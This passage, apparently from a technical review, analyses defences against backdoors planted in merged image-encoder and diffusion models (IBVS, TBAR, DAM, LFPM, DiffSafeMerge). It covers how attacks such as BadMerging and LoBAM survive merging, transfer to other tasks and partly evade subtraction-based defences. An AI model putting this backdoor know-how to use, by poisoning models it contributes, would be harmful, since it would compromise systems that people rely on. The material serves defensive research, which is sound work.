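The choice of defender trigger matters slightly. The BadNets pattern did better than the white square on CIFAR100 at both 0.1 and 0.3, and about the same on ImageNet100. These rows have no standard deviations, so it is hard to know whether the advantage is reliable. Pawlak and colleagues don't state which trigger they used at 0.5, so that result can't be added to either trigger's curve.

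On ImageNet100, IBVS at a strength of 0.3 lowered the ASR by 17 to 19 points, compared with 13 points from adding four clean models to a merge of six. IBVS also lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while the extra models raised it slightly.

### Why the attack survives at strength 0.5

The simple geometry does not explain these results very well. The cosine of 0.2 in the example was invented, and Pawlak and colleagues report values of 0.5 or more between BadNets and BadMerging vectors. If the cosine were 0.5, the vectors were equally long and the subtraction had its own coefficient, a strength of 0.2 would already cancel a tenth of the attacker's backdoor vector. At a strength of 0.5, the backdoor component would be −0.15, and the model should have been less likely than before to choose the attacker's class. Instead, it chose that class for half of the triggered ImageNet100 pictures.

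There are several possible reasons. The defender's vector may overlap less with the attacker's than the reported cosines suggest, or λ may scale the subtraction after all, in which case the defender removed much less than half a vector. Part of the attack may also rely on a weakness in the base model that the subtraction doesn't repair, in which case even perfect removal of the backdoor vector would leave an ASR well above zero. The published results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

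It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the backdoor in the defender's vector, because changing a model's weights in almost any direction might disturb a finely tuned trigger. Pawlak and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to measure the ASR after subtracting a random vector of the same length or the difference between two clean models trained with different seeds. If the clean difference worked nearly as well, the defender would not need to train a backdoor, and the explanation based on shared backdoor structure would be wrong. The two defender triggers gave similar results on ImageNet100, which both explanations would predict.

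### Results with other image encoders

Pawlak and colleagues repeated the test at strength 0.5 with two other encoders, ConvNeXt and ViT-L/14.

| Encoder and dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, IBVS | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR100 | 11.03 ± 3.71 | 6.91 ± 4.60 | 90.71 | 90.06 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet100 | 3.97 ± 1.57 | 1.39 ± 0.83 | 88.71 | 88.39 |
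| ViT-L/14, CIFAR100 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 93.85 | 92.72 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet100 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 91.19 | 90.99 |

With ConvNeXt, the ASR fell on both datasets, but the CIFAR100 drop of about 4 points is no larger than the standard deviations and may be partly chance. The ImageNet100 drop is more convincing, although the attack already failed 96% of the time without a defence. IBVS lowered accuracy slightly more than Pawlak and colleagues calculated. Their table of defence results lists undefended accuracies of 90.62% and 88.63%, but these are from merges without an attacker. The attacked merges scored 90.71% and 88.71%, so IBVS lowered accuracy by 0.65 and 0.32 points, not 0.56 and 0.24.

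ViT-L/14 can't show whether the defence works against ordinary BadMerging, because the attack had an ASR below 0.3% before any subtraction. But it does show how the defence affects accuracy, which fell by 1.13 points on CIFAR100, the largest loss in any of these experiments. The defended model made about 18% more mistakes and was no safer. Pawlak and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as typically below one point, which is a fair summary. But a defender doesn't know whether the merge contains a backdoor, so the defence will often reduce accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove.

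In these results, ViT-B/32 was the only encoder for which both ordinary BadMerging was a serious threat and IBVS greatly reduced it. The choice of encoder can also matter far more than the subtraction. An undefended ViT-L/14 merge had a lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than any defended ViT-B/32 merge, though the larger model takes more compute to train and run.

### What a defender could do with the trigger

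A related method gives an idea of how well subtraction can work when the defender knows what to subtract. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, studied single backdoored CLIP models rather than merges. They assumed that someone had already discovered the attack and collected examples of it. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), takes the backdoored model and fine-tunes it further on a small set of triggered pictures labelled with the attacker's class. This strengthens the backdoor on purpose. The weight change from the extra training, $\hat{\tau}_t$, is an estimate of the backdoor's direction, and the defender subtracts a multiple of it from the original backdoored model:

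$$\hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha \hat{\tau}_t$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the backdoored model and $\alpha$ is the subtraction strength. Abdelraheem and colleagues used 2,000 triggered images and found the best $\alpha$ by trying a range of values. They tested three kinds of trigger (a square patch, overlaid noise and a subtle warping of the image) on three datasets, again with ViT-B/32.

On CIFAR100, TBAR reduced the patch attack's success rate from 99.96% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.77% to 85.61%. Across all nine combinations of trigger and dataset, it reduced the attack success rate by at least 97.9% and accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

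TBAR removes almost the whole backdoor, while IBVS at a strength of 0.5 removes 59% of the ASR on CIFAR100 and 40% on ImageNet100. But TBAR also reduces accuracy more, even though its vector comes from the actual trigger and the actual backdoored model. The accuracy loss with IBVS may be small because the subtraction stops before the backdoor is gone, so it is not good evidence that the defender's vector separates the backdoor cleanly from the task.

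The comparison is limited because Abdelraheem and colleagues tested injected triggers, which may be easier to subtract than BadMerging's, and tested the backdoor at full strength, whereas merging would have diluted it. For defenders who don't know the trigger, they proposed a version that first reconstructs a substitute trigger from the suspect model using some clean data, and they report that it kept over 90% of clean accuracy. This version targets the suspect model's own backdoor, whereas IBVS subtracts the same white-square vector from every merge. IBVS is simpler, but it relies much more on backdoors being alike.

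### What IBVS assumes

Pawlak and colleagues call IBVS "assumption-free" in their abstract, but in an appendix on limitations they say it makes minimal assumptions and describe it as "rather a simple defense baseline than a final robust solution". The claim in the abstract is reasonable if it means that the defender needs no information about the attack. IBVS doesn't require the attacker's dataset, trigger or target class, but it does rely on several other assumptions.

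The defender has to start from the same base model as the contributors, because a backdoor vector is meaningless for a network with a different architecture or pre-training. Merging already requires a shared base model, so this adds no new restriction.

Weight changes also have to be additive. The defender computes the vector from two models trained on one dataset and subtracts it from a merge of other models, expecting it to have the same effect there. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which most research on merging shares, and say it holds when the base model is large enough and has had enough pre-training. They tested only image classifiers like CLIP and leave open whether IBVS would work for large language models.

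The assumption most open to doubt is that unknown backdoors resemble the defender's. If the attacker's vector were at right angles to the white-square vector (a cosine of zero), the subtraction would leave the backdoor component unchanged and alter the weights only in unrelated ways. Pawlak and colleagues support the assumption with evidence from BadNets and BadMerging, but neither attack was designed to avoid this defence. IBVS is less effective against the attacks that Pawlak and colleagues strengthened themselves.

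They could also watch the ASR fall as they raised the subtraction strength. A real defender doesn't have the attacker's trigger and can measure only clean accuracy, which shows when the subtraction is too strong but not whether it is strong enough to remove the backdoor.

All of the defence results come from single-task merges. Pawlak and colleagues also ran BadMerging in six-task merges, where its ASR was 99.9%, but they report no results for IBVS there. The geometry suggests that IBVS would work less well in those merges. With λ = 0.2, the merge holds twice as much of the attacker's vector as a ten-model average does, so for the same cosine the defender has to subtract twice as much, which also doubles the unrelated change. Only one contributor has learned each task, so there are no other models for that task to offset the damage. When Zhu and colleagues later tried IBVS in six-task merges,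 it reduced accuracy far more than in any of the single-task experiments.

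## The view that backdoor and task weights must be separated by training

Averaging and subtraction both change a merged model's weights without checking how the model responds to images. Zhu and colleagues consider backdoor and task weights too entangled for such direct editing. They propose running the merged model on data, finding something that disturbs it the way a trigger would, and training the model against that disturbance.

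### Why arithmetic may not be enough

Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight in the attacker's model by 0.30, of which 0.20 helps with the task and 0.10 belongs to the backdoor. The defender sees only the 0.30. Resetting the weight to its base value removes both parts, and scaling the change down shrinks both by the same fraction. Subtracting the changes made by the defender's own backdoor would remove exactly the backdoor part if those changes were 0.10 for this weight and the right amount for every other weight, but the defender can't check whether they are.

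Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence their own test of IBVS, which lowered accuracy by about 21 points and still left an ASR of 64%. But the defender's vector may have been a poor match for the attacker's, so the result doesn't prove that the weights are inseparable. Abdelraheem and colleagues' results with the real trigger suggest that subtraction can separate at least some backdoors from their tasks when the defender knows what to subtract. The harder problem is finding what to subtract without the trigger.

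A better argument for training comes from a figure that Zhu and colleagues report with little comment. They merged six classifiers, and the attacker's target was a class in Cars196, a dataset of car models. The Cars196 classifier came from an honest contributor, yet even before merging it assigned 79.31% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class. The honest contributor's fine-tuning had not repaired the base model's weakness to the trigger. Subtracting the attacker's backdoor vector would leave that weakness in place, whereas training can repair it along with the backdoor.

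### Defence-Aware Merging

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed Defence-Aware Merging (DAM) in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*. DAM learns which weight changes to keep as it merges models. They first measured how ordinary merging affects backdoors, using six ViT-B/32 models that classified handwritten digits (MNIST), cars (Cars), aerial photographs (RESISC45), satellite images (EuroSAT), house numbers (SVHN) and textures (DTD). They put backdoors into the RESISC45 and EuroSAT models with TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers.

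Yang and colleagues describe two effects. "Backdoor succession" means a backdoor survives the merge on its own task. After plain averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 86.16% on RESISC45 and 100% on EuroSAT. "Backdoor transfer" means a backdoor from one contributor makes the merged model more vulnerable on a task whose own contributor was honest. The clean SVHN model had an ASR of 36.24%, which rose to 73.15% on the same task after merging. They suggest that models for different tasks rely on some of the same weights, so an attacker who changes those weights affects every task that uses them.

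The evidence for transfer is less clear than the evidence for succession. Averaging also lowered accuracy on SVHN from 96.30% to 66.04%, and a model that is worse at reading house numbers may be easier to mislead with any pattern. A merge of six clean models would be the natural comparison. The effect also varied by task. After averaging, ASR fell slightly on Cars, from 2.39% to 1.37%, and rose by only about 3 points on DTD.

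DAM adds a mask to the merge formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \,(m \odot \Delta\theta_i)$$

The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every weight, and $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight. A value of 1 keeps the contributors' changes to a weight, and a value of 0 resets that weight to the base model's value. All the contributors share one mask. DAM then divides the masked task vectors by the mask's average value, so that a mask with many zeros doesn't leave the merged model too close to the base model.

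The theory uses two masks, one to reduce interference between tasks and another to detect backdoor weights. In the implementation, Yang and colleagues set the two equal and train a single mask on both goals.

The defender needs pictures from every task but no labels. Without labels, DAM cannot measure whether a prediction is correct, so it uses entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class and high when it spreads it over many. Training repeats three steps.

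1. Merge the models with the current mask and adjust the merging coefficients to lower the entropy on ordinary pictures.
2. For each task, adjust a single small perturbation that lowers the merged model's entropy when added to that task's pictures. This perturbation stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Adjust the mask to lower the entropy on both ordinary and perturbed pictures. A constant sets how much the perturbed pictures count.

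The stand-in relies on earlier findings that a trigger shifts a backdoored model's internal representation of every picture in roughly the same direction, whatever the trigger looks like. If so, one perturbation per task can imitate a trigger whose shape and position the defender doesn't know.

In Yang and colleagues' objective, the perturbation and the mask both lower the same entropy. A model can have low entropy while confidently choosing the wrong class, so the objective doesn't require the mask to restore the right answer on perturbed pictures. The mask also multiplies each weight change by one number, so it can't split a change that is partly task and partly backdoor, like the 0.30 in the example above. DAM therefore relies on the backdoor being mostly in weights the tasks don't need.

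The table compares DAM with plain averaging and two other learned methods. AdaMerging chooses a coefficient for each layer using the entropy on unlabelled pictures. Concrete also learns a mask to reduce interference between tasks. Neither is designed to stop backdoors. The figures are percentages, and "attacked tasks" are those whose contributor supplied a backdoored model.

| Method | Accuracy, two backdoored models | ASR, attacked tasks | ASR, all six tasks | Accuracy, four backdoored models | ASR, attacked tasks | ASR, all six tasks |
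|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.46 | 93.08 | 53.82 | 71.94 | 75.54 | 68.88 |
| AdaMerging, per layer | 85.47 | 73.19 | 37.08 | 85.60 | 41.60 | 40.70 |
| Concrete, per layer | 85.93 | 70.83 | 37.66 | 86.59 | 44.51 | 44.83 |
| DAM | 85.23 | 64.47 | 35.77 | 85.86 | 33.95 | 36.06 |
| Six clean models, used separately | 91.19 | 33.24 | 24.78 | 91.19 | 22.41 | 24.78 |

Over the six tasks, DAM's ASR is 18 points lower than plain averaging's, and its accuracy is 14 points higher. AdaMerging achieves most of this improvement, though it isn't designed to remove backdoors. DAM's six-task ASR is only 1.3 points lower than AdaMerging's with two backdoored models, and 4.6 points lower with four. In both cases, DAM's accuracy is within a point of the best method's.

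The averages also combine two very different results. With two backdoored models, DAM's ASR on RESISC45 was 43.38%, close to the 42.11% of a clean RESISC45 model, so little of that backdoor remained. On EuroSAT it was 85.56%, compared with 24.37% for a clean model, so that backdoor survived nearly intact. Fisher merging, another method with no security purpose, had a lower average ASR than DAM on these two tasks (59.59%), though its accuracy over all six tasks was about 9 points lower.

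When Yang and colleagues added a second, clean model for each of the two attacked tasks, DAM's average ASR fell from 35.77% to 24.52%, about the level of the clean models. Plain averaging of the duplicate models, as Arora and colleagues recommend, gave 29.51% in the same setting. These results suggest that dilution and learned masks can complement each other when the defender can find more models.

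Yang and colleagues also tested DAM against BadMerging, which raised the six-task ASR by about a point, to 36.35% with two backdoored models and 37.11% with four. These averages include the TrojViT backdoors and tasks that BadMerging may not have targeted, so the small increase doesn't show that DAM would stop an attack that reaches 98% on its target task.

DAM is only partly a low-cost defence. It needs no labels and doesn't retrain the contributors' models, and someone who already uses AdaMerging has the images it needs and much of the setup. But it is much more demanding than adding and subtracting a few vectors, because the mask has as many entries as the model has weights, and learning it takes repeated passes through the merged model with data from every task.

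### Cross-task linearity

The second trained method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM) by Zhu and colleagues, trains an extra model to counteract the backdoor and mixes it with the merged model. To train the extra model efficiently, LFPM predicts how the mixture will behave without building it at every step. The prediction relies on cross-task linearity, an approximate pattern that earlier research found in models fine-tuned from the same base model.

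Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Cross-task linearity means that mixing two models' weights gives nearly the same features as running both models and mixing their features:

$$f^{(\ell)}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_i + \alpha\theta_j\big) \approx (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j)$$

Here $f^{(\ell)}$ gives the features at layer $\ell$, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights of the two models, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second).

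Neural networks are not linear, so the two sides normally differ. Zhu and colleagues show that the size of the difference, $\Delta(\alpha)$, has an upper limit:

$$\|\Delta(\alpha)\| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2}{2}$$

The vector $\delta = \theta_j - \theta_i$ is the difference between the models' weights, and $\lambda_{\max}$, which is unrelated to the merging coefficient λ, is the largest curvature on the straight line between them. The proof expands the features around one model. The constant and linear terms are the same on both sides of the approximation, so they cancel and leave only the curvature.

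For example, two models might each have a single weight, 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and the feature $f(\theta) = \theta^2$. Halfway between them the weight is 2 and the feature is 4, while the average of the two models' features is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, a difference of 1. The curvature of $\theta^2$ is 2 everywhere and $\delta$ is 2, so the bound is 0.25 × 2 × 4 / 2, which is also 1. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the difference and the bound both fall to 0.36.

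The approximation is therefore best when the models are close together, the path between them is fairly flat, and $\alpha$ is near 0 or 1. Fine-tuning moves models apart, which makes the approximation worse, so Zhu and colleagues train at values of $\alpha$ near 1 and try to flatten the path.

### How LFPM trains a counter-vector

LFPM starts with a merged model and a "shadow dataset" of 10,000 labelled ImageNet images, which need not come from any of the merged tasks. The first of its two stages searches for a perturbation that resembles the unknown trigger.

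Zhu and colleagues' method begins by splitting the merged model's 512-dimensional features into two parts. A learned projection picks out 16 directions from which the classifier predicts the correct label poorly, leaving the directions from which it predicts well. They treat the 16 directions as probably containing adversarial features and the rest as containing the image's ordinary content.

LFPM then learns a visual prompt, a short set of values that the encoder processes together with each picture, leaving the picture's pixels unchanged. Training adjusts the prompt towards three goals. The ordinary part of the features should stay the same in the pre-trained model, which serves as a clean reference. The adversarial part should change strongly in the merged model. The adversarial parts of different pictures should also become similar, because a trigger tends to give different pictures similar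 features.

The lemma that Zhu and colleagues use to justify the split doesn't establish that the 16 learned directions contain the backdoor. They prove, under a first-order approximation, that a disturbance can leave a linear classifier's answer unchanged only if it moves the features at right angles to the directions the classifier uses. This is how they want the repaired model to behave. In the backdoored merge, however, a trigger changes the answer, so it must move the features along directions the classifier uses.

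The second stage trains a model to counteract the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues treat this as one more task after the $k$ contributed ones, so the model's weights are $\theta_{k+1}$. They start from the base model and train it to give the correct ImageNet label with and without the prompt. LFPM then mixes the result with the backdoored merged model and continues training for five more passes through the data.

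1. Change the prompt slightly, within a fixed limit, to make it as harmful as possible.
2. Run the prompted pictures through both the backdoored merge and the new model. Mix their features at values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1.0, and measure how wrong the resulting predictions are.
3. Add the new model's error on ordinary pictures, so that it keeps its accuracy.
4. Update the new model to reduce the total error. The update also includes a tenth of the gradient computed for the backdoored merge, whose own weights stay fixed.

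The trained model's task vector, $\Delta\theta_{k+1}$, is the counter-vector. The defender then combines it with the task vector of the whole merge, $\Delta\theta_m$:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_m + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{k+1}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original merge, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the new model alone. Unlike IBVS, LFPM adds its vector and scales down everything the contributors supplied. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it halves their useful changes along with the backdoor. The new model can probably make up for much of this loss because LFPM mixed it with the merge early in training, which gave it some of what the contributors learned.

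The theory explains the training better than it explains the final result. Zhu and colleagues found that cross-task linearity held along the whole path before the main training, but only for $\alpha$ between about 0.6 and 1.0 afterwards. The $\alpha = 0.8$ they used against LoBAM is inside that range, but the $\alpha = 0.5$ they used against BadMerging is outside it, where the bound is largest. The defence still worked at 0.5, but cross-task linearity cannot be the reason.

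Zhu and colleagues' curvature measurements don't resolve this. During training, the squared distance between the two models grew from 0.33 to 6.85 while the measured curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22, so their product stayed roughly constant. They take this as evidence that LFPM flattens the path. But they measured the curvature of the training loss at the new model's end of the path, whereas the bound concerns the curvature of the features along the whole path. The product also ended slightly lower than it began, even though the range over which linearity held had shrunk.

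### How well LFPM works

The main experiment merged six ViT-B/32 models. The attacker contributed the CIFAR100 model and targeted Cars196. The other four tasks were SUN397 (scenes), EuroSAT, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Pets. Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with three other trained defences.

- SAU (Shared Adversarial Unlearning) looks for altered pictures that fool both the backdoored model and the model under repair, and trains the second model to resist them.
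- SAM (Sharpness-Aware Minimization) trains a model to keep its error low even after the most harmful small change to its weights.
- PAM is similar to SAM but computes its updates at points between the model's initial and current weights.

| Defence | Target ASR, BadMerging (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Target ASR, LoBAM (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 | 63.62 | 86.12 | 58.36 |
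| SAU | 63.00 | 47.00 | 7.30 | 49.23 |
| SAM | 10.03 | 40.55 | 3.18 | 53.66 |
| PAM | 4.42 | 46.72 | 3.07 | 52.19 |
| LFPM | 0.49 | 58.67 | 3.84 | 54.45 |

Against BadMerging, LFPM reduces the attack success rate to 0.49%, and its accuracy is 12 points higher than that of PAM, the next best defence at stopping the attack. The clean Cars196 model on its own has an attack success rate of 79.31%, so LFPM's training evidently repaired the base model's weakness too.

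SAM and PAM do about as well as LFPM against LoBAM, with slightly lower ASR and accuracy one or two points lower. However, this comparison overstates how well SAM and PAM work as independent alternatives, because Zhu and colleagues trained both on the prompts from LFPM's first stage. The close result suggests that most of the protection against LoBAM comes from finding a good stand-in for the trigger, and that a standard training method can provide the rest.

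LFPM's average accuracy loss of 5 points against BadMerging is very uneven across datasets. Accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on EuroSAT and from 43.05% to 33.28% on GTSRB, but by less than half a point on CIFAR100, SUN397 and Pets. The GTSRB drop means the merged model loses nearly a quarter of its correct answers on traffic signs. The losses are probably uneven because the ImageNet pictures used for training look more like everyday photographs than like satellite images or traffic signs.

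The trigger also affected tasks the attacker hadn't targeted. On the other five tasks, adding it changed the merged model's prediction 69.64% of the time, compared with 55.58% for the separate fine-tuned models. This partly supports Yang and colleagues' idea of backdoor transfer, although most of the effect was present before merging. LFPM reduced the merged model's rate to 9.85% against BadMerging. Against LoBAM, LFPM reduced it from 59.01% to 26.68%, a slightly smaller reduction than SAM and PAM achieved.

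In one set of ablation runs, removing the feature split raised the ASR from 1.13% to 3.86% and lowered accuracy from 58.70% to 55.20%. So the split mainly protects accuracy, despite the weaknesses of its justification. Removing both the averaging over $\alpha$ and the gradient from the backdoored merge raised the ASR to 39.93%, but also raised accuracy to 61.62%. Making the prompt more harmful at each step mattered less, since the ASR without it was only 1.44%.

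Zhu and colleagues tested two other groups of six tasks. Against BadMerging, LFPM lowered the ASR from 94.85% to 2.44% in one group and from 100% to 10.40% in the other. The 10.40% is about the rate for a clean model, because the target task was CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of the pictures already belong to the target class. The clean CIFAR-10 model had an ASR of 10.56%. Accuracy rose by 1.33 points in the first group and fell by 1.37 in the second. LFPM's earlier tie with SAM and PAM against LoBAM did not hold in the CIFAR-10 group, where LFPM's ASR was 10.60% and theirs were 26.98% and 29.47%, with almost the same accuracy for all three.

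LFPM also worked with other merging rules. With simple averaging, TIES and DELLA (another method that drops some weight changes before merging), it reduced the ASR from 96% or more to about 1% and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. When two of the six contributors were independent attackers, it reduced the ASR of both attacks to about the level expected from a clean model or lower.

BadMerging barely worked on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder in Pawlak and colleagues' single-task averages, but it had an attack success rate of 85.01% on that encoder in Zhu and colleagues' six-task merge. Using a larger encoder is therefore not a safe substitute for a defence in multi-task merging. In the six-task merge, LFPM reduced the attack success rate to 0.89%, but it also reduced accuracy from 64.98% to 61.93%.

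These are strong results, but they come from one team and have no standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare LFPM with DAM, and the two papers use different attacks and tasks, so their ASRs don't show how much better one is than the other. LFPM is also hard to call a low-cost weight-space defence, because only its last step is arithmetic. Before that, the defender needs labelled images and two stages of training, including training all of an image encoder's weights. However, the amount of computation does not grow with the number of contributors, because LFPM works on the finished merge, and its measured running time compares better with that of IBVS than one might expect.

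### Scoring unverified sources in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The simplest ones take no instructions and assign no classes, so DAM's confidence measure doesn't apply to them. A backdoor in such a model makes it produce one particular image whenever the starting noise contains the trigger. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence for merges of these models that looks for risky weights without any training.

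To use DiffSafeMerge, the defender needs a few clean pictures and a trusted reference model from which all the contributed models are derived. The experiments used eight pictures from CIFAR-10 or four from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of faces. DiffSafeMerge divides the network into blocks and scores the risk of each contributor's changes to each block.

To do this, it removes one contributor's changes to one block and compares the merged model's noise predictions with and without them. It does this on ordinary noisy pictures and on "stressed" ones with extra noise, a patch, a mask or a texture added. None of these patterns relies on information about the real trigger. A block gets a high suspicion score if its changes have a much larger effect under stress than on ordinary inputs, and this extra effect points in a similar direction when the two contributors are mixed at 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The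 score falls if removing the changes makes the model worse at removing noise from clean pictures. If a contributor has at least one very suspicious block, all its other blocks also receive at least a set minimum score.

The defence then shrinks each contributor's coefficient for each block:

$$c_{i,g} = \alpha_i\,(1 - \eta\, a_{i,g})$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the coefficient the defender originally wanted for contributor $i$, $a_{i,g}$ is the risk score for that contributor's block $g$, and $\eta$ is the overall strength. For example, suppose two contributors each have a coefficient of 0.5, their risk scores for a block are 0.9 and 0.7, and $\eta = 1$. Their new coefficients are 0.05 and 0.15. DiffSafeMerge moves the block back towards the trusted reference rather than giving the missing 0.80 to either contributor, since both might be malicious. A separate limit caps the total reduction for any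 block at 0.85.

The method tries five values of $\eta$ from 0 to 1 and keeps the largest one that raises the error on clean pictures by no more than 2%.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested 14 merges of two models each, using four attacks. Six merges either included a clean model or combined two models backdoored on faces, and the other eight used CIFAR-10. Plain averaging already had an attack success rate of zero in ten merges. In the other four, the rate was between 48% and 100% in three BadMerging cases and 0.2% in one case with another attack. With DiffSafeMerge, no triggered sample matched the attacker's image in any of the 14 merges. For each CIFAR-10 target, there were no successes in 3,072 attempts, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.125%.

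This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers had tuned the method's settings on two of the three serious cases. In both, plain averaging had also ruined the model's ordinary pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of picture quality for which lower is better, was above 400, compared with about 50 for the successful merges, so anyone who looked at the output would have noticed a problem. Only the third case, a merge of two backdoored face models, had not been used for tuning. DiffSafeMerge reduced its ASR from 48% to zero without much change in FID.

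It is also unclear whether the risk scores are necessary. On one of the tuning cases, shrinking all the contributors' changes equally brought the ASR to zero with a lower (better) FID than the full method, 51.73 compared with 57.11. Shrinking randomly chosen blocks stopped the attack too, although picture quality varied. Using only the trusted reference, without either contributor's model, gave an FID of 52.35, so the test can't show whether the defended merge kept anything useful the contributors had learned.

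The scores can also fail. When the researchers used 16 clean pictures instead of eight, the ASR in that case returned to 100%. The amount of shrinking seems to matter most. The attack succeeded every time with $\eta$ at 0.5, less than 1% of the time at 0.75 and never at 1. Chen and colleagues saw a similarly sharp drop when averaging language models. DiffSafeMerge may work largely by diluting the contributed models with one the defender already trusts.

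Of the methods here, DiffSafeMerge comes closest to a low-cost defence. It trains no model, needs only a few unlabelled images and took about 16 minutes of GPU time per merge on average. But it needs a trusted reference and many runs of the model to compute the scores. Shrinking every contributor equally would take even fewer resources, and it worked just as well in the one case where both were tested.

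## Whether different backdoors share a direction in weight space

Unlike averaging and LFPM, IBVS relies on the defender's backdoor vector pointing partly the same way as the attacker's.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states that, to remove a backdoor almost completely, an update should point in the opposite direction to what the model learned from the backdoor and at right angles to what it learned from clean data. In a 2024 study of 14 attacks and 12 defences, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also used orthogonality as one of two key properties to explain why defences often fail on certain attacks. But IBVS has a more specific requirement, that two backdoors made by different people overlap.

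### The measured similarities

Pawlak and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of backdoor vectors. They used the image datasets CIFAR100, ImageNet100 and TinyImageNet100.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two BadMerging vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Two BadNets vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One BadMerging and one BadNets vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
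| Two ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

An image encoder has tens of millions of weights, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine very close to zero, so all of these figures are high by comparison. Pawlak and colleagues point out that BadMerging vectors resemble each other more than ordinary task vectors do, and conclude that triggers optimised against the same base model have a common structure.

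The third row matters most for IBVS, because the defender makes a simple BadNets-style backdoor and hopes it overlaps with an optimised one. The overlap looks large on ImageNet100, at 0.67.

### What a shared clean model would do to the figures

If two backdoor vectors use the same clean model, some of their similarity comes from that model rather than from the backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and the argument is this report's own.

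Suppose that a clean model $c$ and two backdoored models $b_1$ and $b_2$ all learned the same thing, $m$, and differ only by random variation between training runs. Then $c = m + e_0$, $b_1 = m + e_1$ and $b_2 = m + e_2$. The three noise vectors are independent, so they are nearly at right angles to each other, and all have length $\sigma$. It follows that

$$v_1 = b_1 - c = e_1 - e_0, \qquad v_2 = b_2 - c = e_2 - e_0$$

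$$v_1 \cdot v_2 \approx e_0 \cdot e_0 = \sigma^2, \qquad \|v_1\|^2 \approx \|v_2\|^2 \approx 2\sigma^2$$

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Three models that are equally far apart form an equilateral triangle with 60° angles, so subtracting one model from each of the other two gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. This would be true even if all three models were clean.

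If the pairs did share a clean model, noise alone would therefore give a cosine of about 0.5, not zero. The BadNets cosines are below 0.5, so the two backdoored models are farther from each other than from the clean model. The cross-attack cosine for CIFAR100 is almost exactly 0.5. The BadMerging cosines are above 0.5. At 0.72, two backdoored models are only about three quarters as far from each other as from the clean model, so they have something in common that the clean model lacks. This could be the backdoor, or a side effect of training with an extra backdoor loss.

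A real defender would get less overlap than the table suggests, because they train a separate clean model whose noise is unrelated to the attacker's. Suppose the two vectors also share a real backdoor component of squared length $B$. With a common clean model the cosine is $(B + \sigma^2)/(B + 2\sigma^2)$, and with separate clean models it is $B/(B + 2\sigma^2)$. A cosine of $x$ measured with a common clean model therefore falls to $2x - 1$ with separate ones. The cross-attack figures would drop from 0.50, 0.67 and 0.57 to about 0.01, 0.33 and 0.15. These are rough estimates, because the BadNets results show that the noise can't be exactly equal in all the models.

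Such a drop would partly explain why IBVS removes less of the attack than the published cosines predict. But it doesn't fit the CIFAR100 result, where IBVS more than halved the ASR even though the corrected overlap is almost zero. Either the vectors didn't share a clean model, or the subtraction disturbs the trigger for some reason other than overlap.

Pawlak and colleagues don't state which clean models they used for the comparison. The only way they spell out to make several backdoor vectors is to subtract different clean models from a single backdoored model. Vectors made that way also share an endpoint, and they contain the same backdoor. If the BadMerging row came from such vectors, it wouldn't show whether different backdoors are alike. The cross-attack row can't have this problem, although its pairs could still share a clean model.

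The measured cosines suggest that the BadMerging and BadNets vectors share something. When an average covers every possible pair of many vectors, the cross-attack cosine can't be much higher than the square root of the product of the two within-attack cosines. That limit is 0.48 for CIFAR100, 0.58 for ImageNet100 and 0.55 for TinyImageNet100, and all three measured values exceed it. One possible explanation is that each BadMerging vector was matched with a BadNets vector from the same clean model or random seed. Another is that there were only a few vectors, which makes the limit looser. Using a separate clean model for every vector would settle the question, because independent noise would then give a cosine of zero.

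### What happens when one backdoor is added to another

Cosines compare weights and don't show how a model behaves. Pawlak and colleagues also tested whether one backdoor strengthens another. They added $\lambda_1$ times one backdoor vector and $\lambda_2$ times another to a clean model, then measured how often the first backdoor's trigger worked (its ASR). They call it positive backdoor transfer if this ASR rises as $\lambda_2$ increases.

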